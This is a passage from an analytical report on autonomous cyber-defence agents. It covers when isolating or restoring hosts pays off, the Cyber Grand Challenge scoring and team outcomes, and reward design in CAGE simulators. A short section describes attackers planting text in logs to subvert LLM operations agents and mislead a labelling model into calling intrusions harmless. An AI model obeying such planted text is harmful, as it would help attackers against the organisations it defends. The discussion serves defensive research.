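Their scoring counts the cost of an action only when no intrusion is under way, which would lower the threshold for the retail company's server from 50% to 33%. But customers can't pay while the payment server is isolated, whether or not the attack is real, so a company should normally count the cost in both cases.

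More recent models describe the cost of waiting in more detail. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), which deals with industrial control systems, assigns each host a cost that rises as the attacker progresses, which encourages early resets. *ADAPTD* (2026) lets the defender pass an incident to an emergency team that evicts the attacker immediately. It also acknowledges that the defender has to collect alerts from many parts of the network to keep its belief up to date, which may be hard in real systems.

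Letting an attack run is sometimes better than stopping it. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) models a system that is normal, under attack or failed, with a detector that is always right. If a reset always works and an attack does no harm until it succeeds, waiting for the failure and then resetting is better than resetting at the first sign of attack. When resets are unreliable and a failure would be catastrophic, resetting early is best. The model is very simple, and a journal rejected the paper in 2010 partly for that reason. The case for waiting also depends on a reset undoing all the harm, which may be realistic for a defaced website but not for stolen customer records.

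### Assuming too strong an attacker

Security staff often plan for the worst case, which in this calculation means raising *p* and *L*. If the retail company assumed that attackers compromised 30 of its hosts a day instead of 2, it would estimate a 59% chance that an alert is real, when the actual chance is under 9%. It would then start isolating $50,000 servers on the basis of those alerts.

*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) tested how an assumption about what the attacker can see affects a trained defender. In simulated networks of 50 hosts, a ransomware attacker won by controlling more than 80% of the hosts. One defender trained against an attacker that could see only the hosts it held and their neighbours. The other trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw, including the alerts. Each defender was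 then tested against both kinds of attacker.

The defender trained against the all-seeing attacker restored hosts in 41.85% of its actions, compared with 33.4% for the other defender, and did worse on average. Each defender did relatively better against the kind of attacker it had trained with, so assuming an all-seeing attacker has some value if attackers can read the company's alerts.

Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating the attacker makes a defender overreact to false positives. Their results fit that explanation, but they don't report how many of the restored hosts were clean. The pessimistic defender also settled on limiting its losses during training and stopped looking for a way to win, so poor training may explain part of the gap between the two defenders. The better defender also showed little restraint, restoring a host in a third of its actions and doing nothing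 in only 1.4%.

Attackers have become much more skilful since 2024, but the two attackers in this experiment differed in what they knew. A model that can break into a hardened network still can't see the defender's alerts at the start, so an owner can reasonably assume that an attacker is very capable without assuming that it sees everything, at least until it reaches the monitoring system.

### Attackers who manipulate the defender

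An attacker can also cause false alerts on purpose, so that the agent isolates a payment server the attacker has not broken into. This is easiest when the agent's threshold for acting is low. On the invented figures, each workstation isolation that an attacker provokes costs the company $2,000.

An attacker may instead try to stay just below the threshold. In Hammar and Stadler's 2023 game, the attacker did best when the defender put the probability of an attack at around 25%, which left the defender uncertain but was too low to trigger its actions. Their trained defender acts partly at random, and is more likely to act as that probability rises, so an attacker can't rely on an exact cut-off. This randomness may make it hard for the defender's owner to explain afterwards why it isolated one server but not another with the same alerts.

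Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, trained agents to protect a critical server on an emulated network of 100 hosts by isolating hosts or moving the server. In the harder of two set-ups, the best policy isolated five hosts and preserved 82 of the 100. Ordinary detector errors had little effect, even when the detector missed a quarter of the compromised hosts, but tampering with an agent's observations during training can do lasting damage.

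The researchers let an attacker falsify the status of up to four hosts at each training step, making two clean hosts look compromised and two compromised hosts look clean. The attacker chose the false readings that would mislead the agent most. In the strongest version of the attack, the agents lost the critical server in almost every run.

Han and colleagues' countermeasure searches the training data for readings that an attacker may have changed and reverses them. With it, the defender lost the most important server in under 30% of runs on average, and it helped even when the defender misjudged the number of false readings. On untampered data, the agents still learned good policies in most cases. But the method checks every host at every step, which slows training considerably, and losing that server in more than a quarter of runs would still be unacceptable. It also protects only the training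 process, so a trained agent can still receive false readings on the live network.

Language-model agents are also vulnerable because they read text that attackers can write. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends treating logs as partly written by the attacker, since anyone who sends a request to a system supplies some of the text it logs. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that researchers who manipulated system data this way subverted IT-operations agents in about 90% of attempts and got past three tools designed to detect such manipulation. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, so the rate may be quite different today.

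Taking away an agent's authority to act doesn't fully prevent attackers from exploiting it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers a model that only labels events and writes summaries for human analysts. If an attacker's text leads the model to label an intrusion harmless, the analysts may contain the attack too late.

### Defences against manipulation

One defence is to filter the data before the agent reads it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a filter designed around the structure of the data blocked attacks that had led agents to compromise their own systems, without hurting normal performance. That result covers only the attacks the designers tested, and attackers can adapt. An owner can also give the agent less to read. Hicks and colleagues warn that irrelevant information in an agent's observations may give attackers more ways to influence it,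 although removing too much would hide real attacks.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) combines a filter on log content with a fixed list of responses. The model picks a response from the list, and separate software builds the command from a template and checks every part of it. This stops an attacker from getting the model to write a harmful command. But false evidence can still lead the model to pick a harmful response, such as isolating a healthy payment server.

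Before taking a highly disruptive action, the agent should have to confirm the attack with a source the suspected attacker can't write to, such as traffic records from a separate network device. Confirmation takes time, and an attacker who also controls the network device can forge both the original evidence and the traffic records.

The company can also reduce the cost of mistakes, for example by ending every isolation after 15 minutes unless a second source confirms the alert. A provoked isolation would then cost much less than $2,000, so attackers would have less reason to provoke one. But if the second source misses a real attack, the attacker only has to wait 15 minutes.

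## What the Cyber Grand Challenge showed about machines that interrupt services

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. For about nine hours, seven computer systems attacked one another's software and repaired their own, and their builders were not allowed to intervene. Each system lost points when a rival broke into one of its services and also when it interrupted one of those services itself. DARPA later published the score files, so anyone can check how often acting scored better than waiting.

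### How the final worked

Every system defended its own copies of the same services, small network programs that the organisers had written for the contest and seeded with flaws. The contest used 82 services over 96 rounds, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, an archive of the contest. About 15 ran at any time. Each round lasted at least five minutes. For 270 seconds the organisers sent each service test requests mixed with the rivals' attacks, and used the remaining time for scoring.

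A system could attack a rival's copy of a service. The attack counted if it controlled how the program crashed or read secret data. To protect its own copy, a system could filter network traffic or replace the program with a patched version. Rivals could download each patch and look for security flaws in it.

Replacing a program took the service offline for the whole next round. *House Rules*, the organisers' account of the scoring (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), explains that this penalty imitated real operations, where downtime is very costly. It also made patching a disruptive action that was certain to lose points at first and might bring a benefit later.

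### Scoring availability

The organisers had to score availability because attackers can't exploit a program that does nothing. Without that score, a system could have secured a file-transfer service by replacing it with one that refused every connection.

They measured availability in two ways and used the worse result. Functionality depended on the share of test requests that the replacement answered correctly, out of up to 1,050 in a round. Performance depended on the largest of four increases over the original program: memory, processor time, elapsed time and a quarter of the increase in file size. The first 5% was free. Availability ran from 0 to 1, and each service's score for a round was:

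availability × security × evaluation × 100

The security score was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six rivals that the system exploited. Because these scores were multiplied by an availability score, an offline service scored 0 however secure it was.

In the final, a service that its defender left unchanged earned 200 points in a round when nobody exploited it and 100 when somebody did, assuming it was fully available and the defender earned no points for attacking. In the qualifying event a year earlier, the organisers had run their own attacks on known flaws, and a system that submitted the original program unchanged scored 0. They dropped those attacks from the final because they expected patches to make the attacks useless after the first round. As a result, a defender in the final lost points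 for a flaw only if a rival's machine found it.

The availability measure had weaknesses too. Many services were so small that a slight change looked like a huge slowdown, so the organisers padded them with an unneeded PDF file and code that processed it. Teams learned to remove the padding and use the saved resources for general-purpose hardening, which the performance penalty was meant to discourage. Their replacement services could look faster than the originals even though users gained nothing.

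DARPA kept the exact performance formula secret to stop teams from gaming it. Price and colleagues concluded that the secrecy led some teams to misjudge the penalties. Most teams avoided network filters entirely, partly because they couldn't predict the penalty for using them.

### When a patch earned back its downtime

Let *q* be the chance that a rival exploits an unpatched service in a given round, and *A* the availability of the service after a patch that stops the exploit. Leaving attack points aside, the unpatched service earns an average of 100*q* + 200(1 − *q*), or 200 − 100*q*. The patched service earns 200*A*. Once the patch is running, it does better only if:

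*A* > 1 − *q*/2

If *q* is 20%, the patched service needs an availability above 90%. This is the earlier act-or-wait rule with contest points instead of dollars.

The patch also has to earn back the offline round, which costs 200 − 100*q*. Dividing that loss by the gain in each later round gives the number of patched rounds needed to break even:

(2 − *q*) / (2*A* − 2 + *q*)

Rounded up to whole rounds, the results are:

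| Chance of an exploit each round | Availability 100% | Availability 95% | Availability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 25% | 7 | 12 | 35 |
| 10% | 19 | Never | Never |

A security blogger, fuzyll (2016), used DARPA's score files to calculate what a system that never acted would have earned. Those totals imply that rivals exploited a service in 259 of 1,422 service-rounds (one service for one round), so the average *q* was about 18%. At that rate, a perfect patch needed 10 rounds to break even and a patch with 95% availability needed 23, but the average service was in play for only about 17 rounds.

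The average combines two very different groups of services. Rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 services, so every patch to the other 62 lost points. The 20 exploited services were open to a working attack for about 13 rounds each, long enough for a prompt patch to save more points than it lost.

Price and colleagues judge that patching only in response to an attack would have scored better than patching in advance. But a defender couldn't easily tell when an attack had succeeded. The organisers reported when a program had crashed, but Team Shellphish (2017), a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, points out in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that a crash didn't necessarily mean an exploit.

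### What defending cost each team

DARPA (2016) awarded $2 million to ForAllSecure for its system Mayhem, $1 million to TECHx for Xandra and $750,000 to Shellphish for Mechanical Phish. Jack Davidson of the University of Virginia, which was part of TECHx, later calculated how many points each system gained or lost by defending. The table combines his figures, from *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), with the final scores. Two of the net figures are off by one point because of rounding.

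| System | Final score | Effect on services no rival exploited | Effect on services a rival exploited | Net effect of defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
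| Jima | 246,437 | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

Defending the services that rivals exploited helped all seven systems, but five lost points overall because they also interrupted or slowed services that nobody broke into.

The patches often worked. Davidson found only one service-round in which a rival got past Xandra's defences. Dark Reading's *Team with Carnegie Mellon roots wins machine hacking contest* reports that six of the seven teams patched a service based on the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a computer worm. The systems were much worse at judging which services needed a patch.

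### How Mechanical Phish lost points

Shellphish considered four policies: never patch, patch when exploited, patch after attacking, and always patch. Teams had crashed roughly 70% of the services in the qualifying event, so Shellphish expected rivals to exploit about the same share. It therefore chose to patch everything once, but the share actually exploited was 24%.

Shellphish had also tested its patching methods on programs from the qualifying event. Fewer than 2% of those patches broke a program or slowed it unacceptably, so the team decided not to test each patch during the final. Mechanical Phish then produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they made it too slow. A timing bug also made it submit several patches for the same service, each of which took the service offline for a round. Shellphish estimates that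 it lost about 17,000 points to downtime after patching.

In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched a service, and the measured performance of all its other patched services then collapsed. Its rule was to restore the original program whenever a patch performed badly, so it withdrew every patch, which caused more downtime. In fuzyll's table, it scored 3,808 points over rounds 40 to 42, when an idle system would have scored 8,700. It lost 4,892 points through this chain of errors, more than the 4,048 by which it finished behind fuzyll's idle system.

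The services shared a host, so one overloaded program could slow the rest. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed team whose system withdrew good patches because of such slowdowns. The system's rule for reversing harmful actions was sensible, but it treated a single shared fault as many separate ones. A defensive agent could make the same mistake if a network fault made every host it had recently restored look broken.

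An attacker could also cause such a fault deliberately. One team ended its successful attacks with an endless loop that used up the victim's processor time, which could slow unrelated services. Price and colleagues didn't measure whether the loops changed any scores.

Having no way to reverse an action was no better. Another system had a good policy of usually patching only after an attack, but it left patches in place even when they had reduced a service's availability to zero. At the last minute, its team had removed the code that responded to poor availability.

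Shellphish recalculated its score under other policies. Never patching would have earned 267,065 points and second place. That total is 12,613 points more than the team actually scored, close to Davidson's separate figure of 12,146 for the points it lost by defending. Patching a service only after Mechanical Phish had attacked rivals through the same flaw would have earned 271,506 points and first place. The system's successful attack was good evidence that the flaw was exploitable and that rivals might copy the attack. Both totals are hypothetical, since the rivals might have played differently.

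### How Mayhem won after it stopped playing

Mayhem patched only 10 services. Its team captain, Alex Rebert, told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that the system looked for signs that an exploit was likely. If Mayhem found a flaw within seconds, for example, patching made sense because rivals would probably find it too. Brumley (2018) adds in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that when a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem might keep running the flawed original unless it detected a likely attack.

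The team also tried to make its rivals overreact. When Mayhem could crash a service but not exploit it, Mayhem launched the crash anyway, because the team hoped opponents would take their own service offline to patch it.

Then Mayhem stopped working. It captured its last flag, the proof of a successful attack, in round 49. Its builders noticed that it was sending no network traffic and asked for a reboot. The organisers refused because they found no fault in the hardware or the contest's systems. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, said of full autonomy that "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail".

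Mayhem's builders never established the cause. Mayhem was submitting actions for rounds that had already ended, so they suspect it couldn't process incoming data fast enough.

The failure cost Mayhem very little. Adding up fuzyll's round-by-round scores gives:

| | Rounds 0–49 | Rounds 50–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 145,014 | 125,028 |
| Xandra | 135,470 | 126,566 |
| Mechanical Phish | 131,544 | 122,908 |
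| A system that never acted | 133,200 | 125,300 |

After round 49, Mayhem scored almost exactly what an idle system would have scored. Only Xandra did better over that period, by about 1,500 points, so Mayhem kept most of its early lead. Davidson ranks Mayhem first of the seven finalists for availability over the whole final and sixth for both defence and attack.

Mayhem took the lead by choosing its patches well and kept it partly through luck. Its later scores could have come from an agent that was sensibly holding back or from one that had crashed. A company can't tell these apart from inactivity alone, so it needs a separate check that its agent is still running.

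### Where a system that never acted would have finished

To score an idle system, fuzyll counted a service as exploited in each round when an attack on it succeeded against any team. The idle system's total was 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Shellphish did a similar calculation but counted a service as exploited in every round after the first successful attack on it. This gave the idle system 255,678 points, also enough for third place.

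fuzyll's analysis matches DARPA's archive on the number of rounds and the 400-point maximum, and its team totals match the final scores that Shellphish published. The archive, which Lunge Technology curates, also confirms the offline round. It lists four services that Mechanical Phish replaced in one late round, and fuzyll's table shows that system's score falling from 2,900 to 2,333. The drop is within the 400 to 800 points that a system would normally lose with four services offline.

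Third place is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched, and those attacks would have worked on an idle system. The idle system would have dropped to fourth with 41 more exploited service-rounds in fuzyll's version, or 13 more in Shellphish's. Shellphish doubts that many attacks are missing, since Mayhem patched so few services.

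fuzyll also assumed the idle system would have perfect availability, but the availability measurements were noisy. In a service's first round, before anyone could patch it, average availability ranged from 0.9985 for the luckiest team to 0.9824 for Shellphish. With Shellphish's availability, the idle system would have scored about 253,950 and come fourth. Shellphish's figure may have been low partly because its patched services were slowing the host, which wouldn't happen to an idle system. Neither calculation includes the extra attack points rivals would have earned against an opponent that never patched.

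An idle system would probably have come third or fourth, and on any of these totals it would have beaten at least four of the seven finalists. It would have done well because the attackers missed most of the flaws. All 82 services had at least one flaw, and stronger attackers would have found more. The human teams at the hacking contest that followed were much stronger. Brumley reports that Mayhem entered that contest and came last of 15.

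The organisers could have tested for this weakness by launching their own attacks on the known flaws, as they had in the qualifying event. Price and colleagues say such attacks might have given teams more reason to defend. But an attack prepared for the original program may fail against a patched one that is still vulnerable, so this test would have overrated some patches.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

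DARPA returned to automated patching in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, calls it a spiritual successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. The competing systems had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help, and could use language models. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Virtualization Review's *AIxCC find and fix flaws in software automatically* (2025) argues that models trained on large amounts of code made the results much more useful outside the contest than the 2016 results.

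Daily Security Review's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* reports that the systems found 77% of the vulnerabilities and patched 61%. If they patched only vulnerabilities they had found, they fixed about four in five of those.

Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* describes how the team, a finalist, checked its patches. The team used several patching agents so that one misbehaving agent wouldn't bring down the whole system. For every agent, the patched code had to compile, pass the project's tests and stop the attack that had exposed the flaw. The team acknowledges that these checks show only that a patch is plausible. A patch can pass every test and still break a feature that no test covers.

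These systems worked on source code, not on a running service, so they could discard a patch that failed a test before any user noticed. Patching didn't take a service offline for a round, so it made sense to fix a flaw even if nobody was likely to exploit it.

The interruption comes later, when the owner of a live service installs the patch and may have to restart the service. An owner with a second server can often test the patch there first and then switch users over. The 61% figure is therefore good evidence about whether AI can write repairs, but provides very little evidence about whether an agent should choose when to interrupt a live service.

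### What carries over to isolating hosts

An owner should compare a defensive agent's results with what would have happened if it had left every host alone, and count outages as well as intrusions. Without a similar comparison with an idle system, Mechanical Phish would look like a strong defender, since rivals exploited fewer of its services than of any other system's.

The contest's scoring rules don't carry over to real networks. An exploited service kept half its score, and breaking into it gave the attacker no route to other services. Under those rules, isolating a service to protect it could never improve its score. An isolated service scored 0 because it was unavailable, while a service left running with probability *q* of being exploited had an expected score of 1 − *q*/2, which is at least one half.

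On a company network, an intruder can move on to other hosts. Suppose the harm from an hour of compromise is *d* times the value of an hour of the host's normal work. The contest in effect fixed *d* at one half. Under the earlier act-or-wait rule, isolation that stops all further harm is worthwhile when *q* × *d* is greater than 1. Here *q* is now the probability that an attacker has compromised the host. If *q* is 18%, the contest's average, *d* would have to exceed about 5.5. A clerk's workstation with a path to the order database could easily exceed that threshold, while an isolated test machine with nothing valuable on it would not.

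A good patch in the contest removed the flaw after one offline round of known length. Isolation doesn't fix the host, which stays offline until someone cleans it or decides that the alert was false. The break-even table therefore understates the harm of isolating a host that nobody is available to clean.

Attackers have also improved greatly since 2016. The contest's machines exploited 20 of 82 small programs, while OpenAI's recent models took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run. A higher *q* favours acting. At 50%, a perfect patch makes up for its offline round in three rounds instead of ten. An idle defender finished near third place in 2016 but could do far worse against such attackers.

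## Writing a reward that counts the harm of defending

The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge multiplied each service's score by its availability. Designers of RL rewards mostly add penalties together instead. Each outage then subtracts points, and a well-trained agent will cause an outage whenever it expects to save more points than the outage subtracts.

Many researchers take the penalties in their reward functions from the CAGE challenges. TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, started the challenges in 2021 to encourage work on autonomous defenders. Entrants build defensive (blue) agents for the CybORG simulator. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges used a small company network and the third used a network of drones. In the fourth, released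 in February 2024, five blue agents defend a military base.

### The exchange rates in CAGE 2

In CAGE 2, an attacker starts on a user's machine and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server, which a factory depends on. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, list what the defender loses on each turn:

- 0.1 points for each ordinary host on which the attacker has administrator access
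- 1 point for each server on which the attacker has that access
- 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server
- 1 point if the defender restores any host

Ending malicious processes and planting decoys are free, and a perfect score is zero.

With these numbers, one restore carries the same penalty as ten turns of attacker control over a workstation, or one turn over a server. If 50 turns remain, a restore always works and the attacker doesn't return, restoring a compromised workstation saves 5 points. A restore is then worth its 1-point penalty if the chance of compromise is above 20%. Restoring a compromised server saves 50 points, so the threshold falls to 2%. Both thresholds would be lower if the attacker could spread from the host.

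A server outage cost the retail company 25 times as much as a workstation outage. CAGE 2 gives both the same penalty, so an agent trained on it learns to be quickest to rebuild the machines that most people depend on.

The penalty for an outage also depends on who causes it. The defender loses 10 points for each turn the attacker disrupts the operational server, but 1 point for each turn the defender takes it down to rebuild it. An agent that rebuilt a healthy operational server on all 100 turns of an episode would leave the factory without that server for the whole episode and lose 100 points, the same as for ten turns of disruption by the attacker.

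*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) explains that the restore penalty represents disruption to users. But Foley and colleagues describe only two players, a defender and an attacker. Because there are no simulated users trying to work, the penalty can't rise when more people need the server or when the outage falls on payday. It is one designer's guess at the average harm, and the agent can't find out if the guess is wrong.

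Designers' guesses at the harm of defensive actions differ widely. Yawning Titan, a more abstract gym built for the British military programme, models a network as nodes joined by links. *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) lists its usual penalties as 10 points for isolating a node, 1 for restoring it and 8 for adding a fake node, with 100 points for winning or losing. When Tholl and colleagues added isolation to CybORG, they set the penalty at 0.2 to 0.5 points, where a restore ordinarily loses 1. Relative to restoring a node, the penalty for isolating one is therefore 20 to 50 times larger in Yawning Titan than in CybORG. An agent that learned to isolate nodes sparingly in Yawning Titan might have learned to do so freely in CybORG.

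### Users and missions in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 puts a green agent, which simulates a user, on every host. At each time step, the green agent may do local work, try to reach a service or do nothing. The blue team loses points when the local work fails, whether because an attacker has degraded the host or because a blue agent is restoring it. Blocking traffic between two zones carries no penalty in itself, but the team loses points whenever a user needs the blocked connection.

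The penalties also change with the mission. Each episode has a planning phase, then a mission in one part of the network, then a mission in another. TTCP's rules include these penalties:

| Zone and phase | User can't do local work | User can't reach a service | Attacker disrupts a service, or a user reaches a compromised one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, all phases | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Operational Zone A, planning phase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
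| Operational Zone A, during its mission | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A restore takes five ticks. If the user of a host in Operational Zone A tries to do local work during two of those ticks, the blue team loses 2 points in the planning phase or 20 points during the zone's mission. An agent can therefore learn to delay a restore until the mission ends, which it could never learn from CAGE 2's fixed penalty.

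Green agents also cause false alerts. Each piece of work has a 1% chance of looking malicious, so a green agent that is active on all 500 ticks of an episode would cause about five. They also sometimes open phishing emails, which lets in a real attacker. The defensive agent therefore sees both true and false alerts in training, and it loses points if it restores a busy host unnecessarily.

Some of the penalties in the table are still odd. During its mission, Operational Zone A is cut off from every other network, and the penalty for failing to reach a service there falls to zero. Machines inside the zone can still connect to one another, so a blue agent that broke those connections during the most important phase would receive no penalty. The penalty is also the same for every user in a zone. An owner who adapted these rules would have to set a higher penalty for disrupting the one person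 who runs payroll than for disrupting a colleague who is reading the news.

### A charge missing from the published rules

The simulator also deducts one point for every restore, a penalty missing from TTCP's reward tables. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found that this penalty made up 41.4% of the total loss for KEEP and 27.3% for H-MARL Expert, two published defenders. KEEP scored 50.89 points worse than H-MARL, and the difference in their restore penalties accounted for 40.3 of those points.

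A note in the simulator's code describes the penalty for rebuilding a host as a flat penalty for the host's downtime. CAGE 4 already penalises downtime when users' work fails, so it counts the same harm twice. The flat penalty gives an agent some reason not to rebuild a host that nobody is using, but researchers who read only the published tables won't know about it.

Rice and colleagues also found that the simulator penalizes restores that never run. If an agent is still busy with one action, the simulator silently discards any new order, but still deducts a point if the order was a restore. KEEP checks whether it is busy before acting. With that check switched off, it lost 99.58 more points an episode, almost all of them for discarded restores. A designer should apply the penalty only when the simulator carries out the action, since otherwise the agent learns from penalties for harm that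 did not occur.

### Changing the size of the penalties

In a 2023 study, Bates and colleagues retrained the winning CAGE 2 agent with altered penalties, 15 times for each version. They scored every agent on the original penalties to make the results comparable. Each agent faced either B-line, an attacker that knows the network's layout and heads almost straight for the operational server, or Meander, which explores one part of the network at a time.

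Dividing every penalty by ten keeps the ratios between them the same, so the ideal behaviour doesn't change. Results against B-line barely changed, but against Meander the average loss over 100 turns rose from 17.0 points to 43.7. The researchers suggest that such small penalties gave the learning algorithm too weak a signal. Multiplying every penalty by ten produced about the same final scores as the original penalties.

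Another version kept the 0.1 penalty but multiplied the larger ones by ten, and it also did badly against Meander, losing 42.2 points. If the increase applied to restores too, as the published list of values implies, the penalty for one restore equaled the penalty for a whole episode, 100 turns, of attacker control over a workstation. The agent then had almost no direct reason to clean workstations, which may be why it failed against an attacker that works through them thoroughly.

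Adding a reward of 0.1 or 1 on turns that would otherwise have scored zero made little difference. Rewarding the agent for exploring unfamiliar situations, a technique called curiosity, didn't help either. An owner who corrects the relative weights in a reward therefore can't assume that the agent will behave accordingly. The size of the numbers affects what the agent learns, so the owner can tell whether the correction worked only from the agent's behaviour after training.

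### Rewarding only the outcome

CAGE 2 uses a dense reward, which scores many states and actions at every step, whereas a sparse reward scores only a few outcomes. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that dense rewards give states and actions arbitrary relative weights, which can push an agent towards worse defences. In CAGE 2, for example, the defender loses the same 0.1 points for an attacker on an operational host as for one on a user's machine, although the operational host is much closer to the attacker's target.

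One study compared five rewards in Yawning Titan, on networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes arranged in a line. The attacker attacked on 90% of steps, and every attack succeeded. The defender could scan the network, restore a node or place a decoy. For each combination of reward, network size and order of play, the study trained 25 agents and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

The agents could not be compared by their own rewards, because each reward uses a different scale. The usual rewards can also miss intrusions. If the attacker takes over a node and the defender restores it within the same step, the network looks clean when the simulator calculates the reward. Bates and colleagues therefore counted compromised nodes both during and at the end of each step and used the larger number as the "ground-truth score", where lower is better. If three nodes are compromised mid-step and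 two at the end, the score is 3.

| Reward | Points at each step | Average compromised nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | 10.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised node | 6.29 |
| Usual dense | −1 for each compromised node, plus charges for actions | 6.21 |

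The averages cover all five network sizes, and most of the gap comes from the larger networks. With 50 nodes, agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward left 6.6 nodes compromised, compared with 16.1 for the usual dense reward. With two nodes, the usual dense reward did slightly better, with 0.85 nodes compromised compared with 0.92.

The results depended heavily on the order of play. On the 50-node network, when the attacker always moved first, agents with either of the two best rewards held it to 0.9 nodes, the best possible result. When the order was random, the sparse positive-negative reward still did best but left 18 nodes compromised, compared with 31 for the usual dense reward. The random order is the more realistic test because real attackers don't take turns.

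The sparse negative reward failed because an agent that learns to avoid total defeat gets no further signal to improve. The two better rewards benefit from every episode starting with a clean network, so the agent earns points from the first step and learns to keep them. An agent that had to start defending a network after a break-in might rarely receive a reward. In further tests on the ten-node network, a dense reward that gave a point for each clean node did about as badly as one that deducted a point for each compromised node. This ruled out the idea that agents simply learn better from positive numbers.

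### Are sparse rewards lower-risk?

Bates and colleagues conclude that well-chosen sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies and make agents use costly actions sparingly, even though the reward doesn't penalise them. In Yawning Titan, both the average result and the worst 5% of results improved. But the ground-truth score counts only compromised nodes, so it doesn't measure whether the defence was disruptive.

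When the attacker moved first, agents with the sparse positive and sparse positive-negative rewards restored a node on all 100 steps. The attacker did nothing on about ten of those steps, so about ten of the restores were on clean nodes. Agents with the usual dense reward, which subtracted half a point per restore, restored on 81 steps. When the defender moved first, decoys were a milder action that worked, so agents with the sparse positive reward placed them on 99 steps and hardly ever restored anything.

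The researchers ran a second set of tests in MiniCAGE, a version of CAGE 2 with its bugs fixed, against the B-line attacker. The results per 100-step episode were:

| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Usual dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosts, average | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Compromised hosts, worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
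| Restores of user machines | 62.9 | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Restores of servers | 3.4 | 12.3 | 69.3 |

The sparse positive reward did slightly better on average than the usual dense reward, but its worst results were much worse, and the attacker disrupted the most important server about nine times as often. On these figures, an owner who mainly fears losing that server should prefer the dense reward.

The number of restores, however, favors the sparse positive reward. Agents trained with it kept the attacker among the user machines and rarely had to rebuild a server. If a server outage does 25 times the harm of a workstation outage, as at the retail company, their restores did less than a tenth of the harm of those under the dense reward. They would do less harm overall unless one disruption of the operational server did as much harm as about 250 server restores. Bates and colleagues also suggest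 that the extra disruptions may come from too little exploration in training, which further tuning might fix.

However, the dense-reward agents were a weak comparison. They lost 99 points an episode on CAGE 2's scale, about 86 of them for their own restores. In the 2023 study, the retrained contest winner lost 16 points against the same attacker over the same number of turns. Each restore deducts a point, so that agent averaged at most 16 restores an episode. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) lists losses of 13.8 and 11.4 points for the top two contest entries, which played an earlier version of the game.

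Bates and colleagues didn't tune the training settings in 2026, while the 2023 agent had tuned settings and a hand-written rule for choosing decoys. Even so, the 2023 agent, which used the usual dense reward, restored at most a quarter as often as the sparse positive agents, which averaged 66 restores. The 2026 results are good evidence that simple rewards are easier to learn from, but they don't show that an agent will avoid harming users if the reward doesn't account for them.

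A designer could keep the reward sparse and widen the goal, for example by giving a point only on steps when no attacker controls a host and no user's work fails. A gym with green agents could supply that signal. On a large network, such steps might be too rare for the agent to learn from, so the designer might have to score each part of the network separately.

### Budgets instead of prices

A designer who can't say what an outage is worth may still know how many are tolerable. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the standard way to use that knowledge, which is to keep each kind of harm out of the reward and give it a limit. The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward *R*(π) whose expected cost *C*(π) is no more than a budget *d*. A common training method combines them in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

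*R*(π) − λ × (*C*(π) − *d*)

λ is a penalty weight that the training process adjusts. If the agent exceeds its budget, λ rises, which increases the penalty on actions that use up the budget. If the agent stays well within the budget, λ falls towards zero. The designer chooses the budget, and training finds the value of λ that enforces it.

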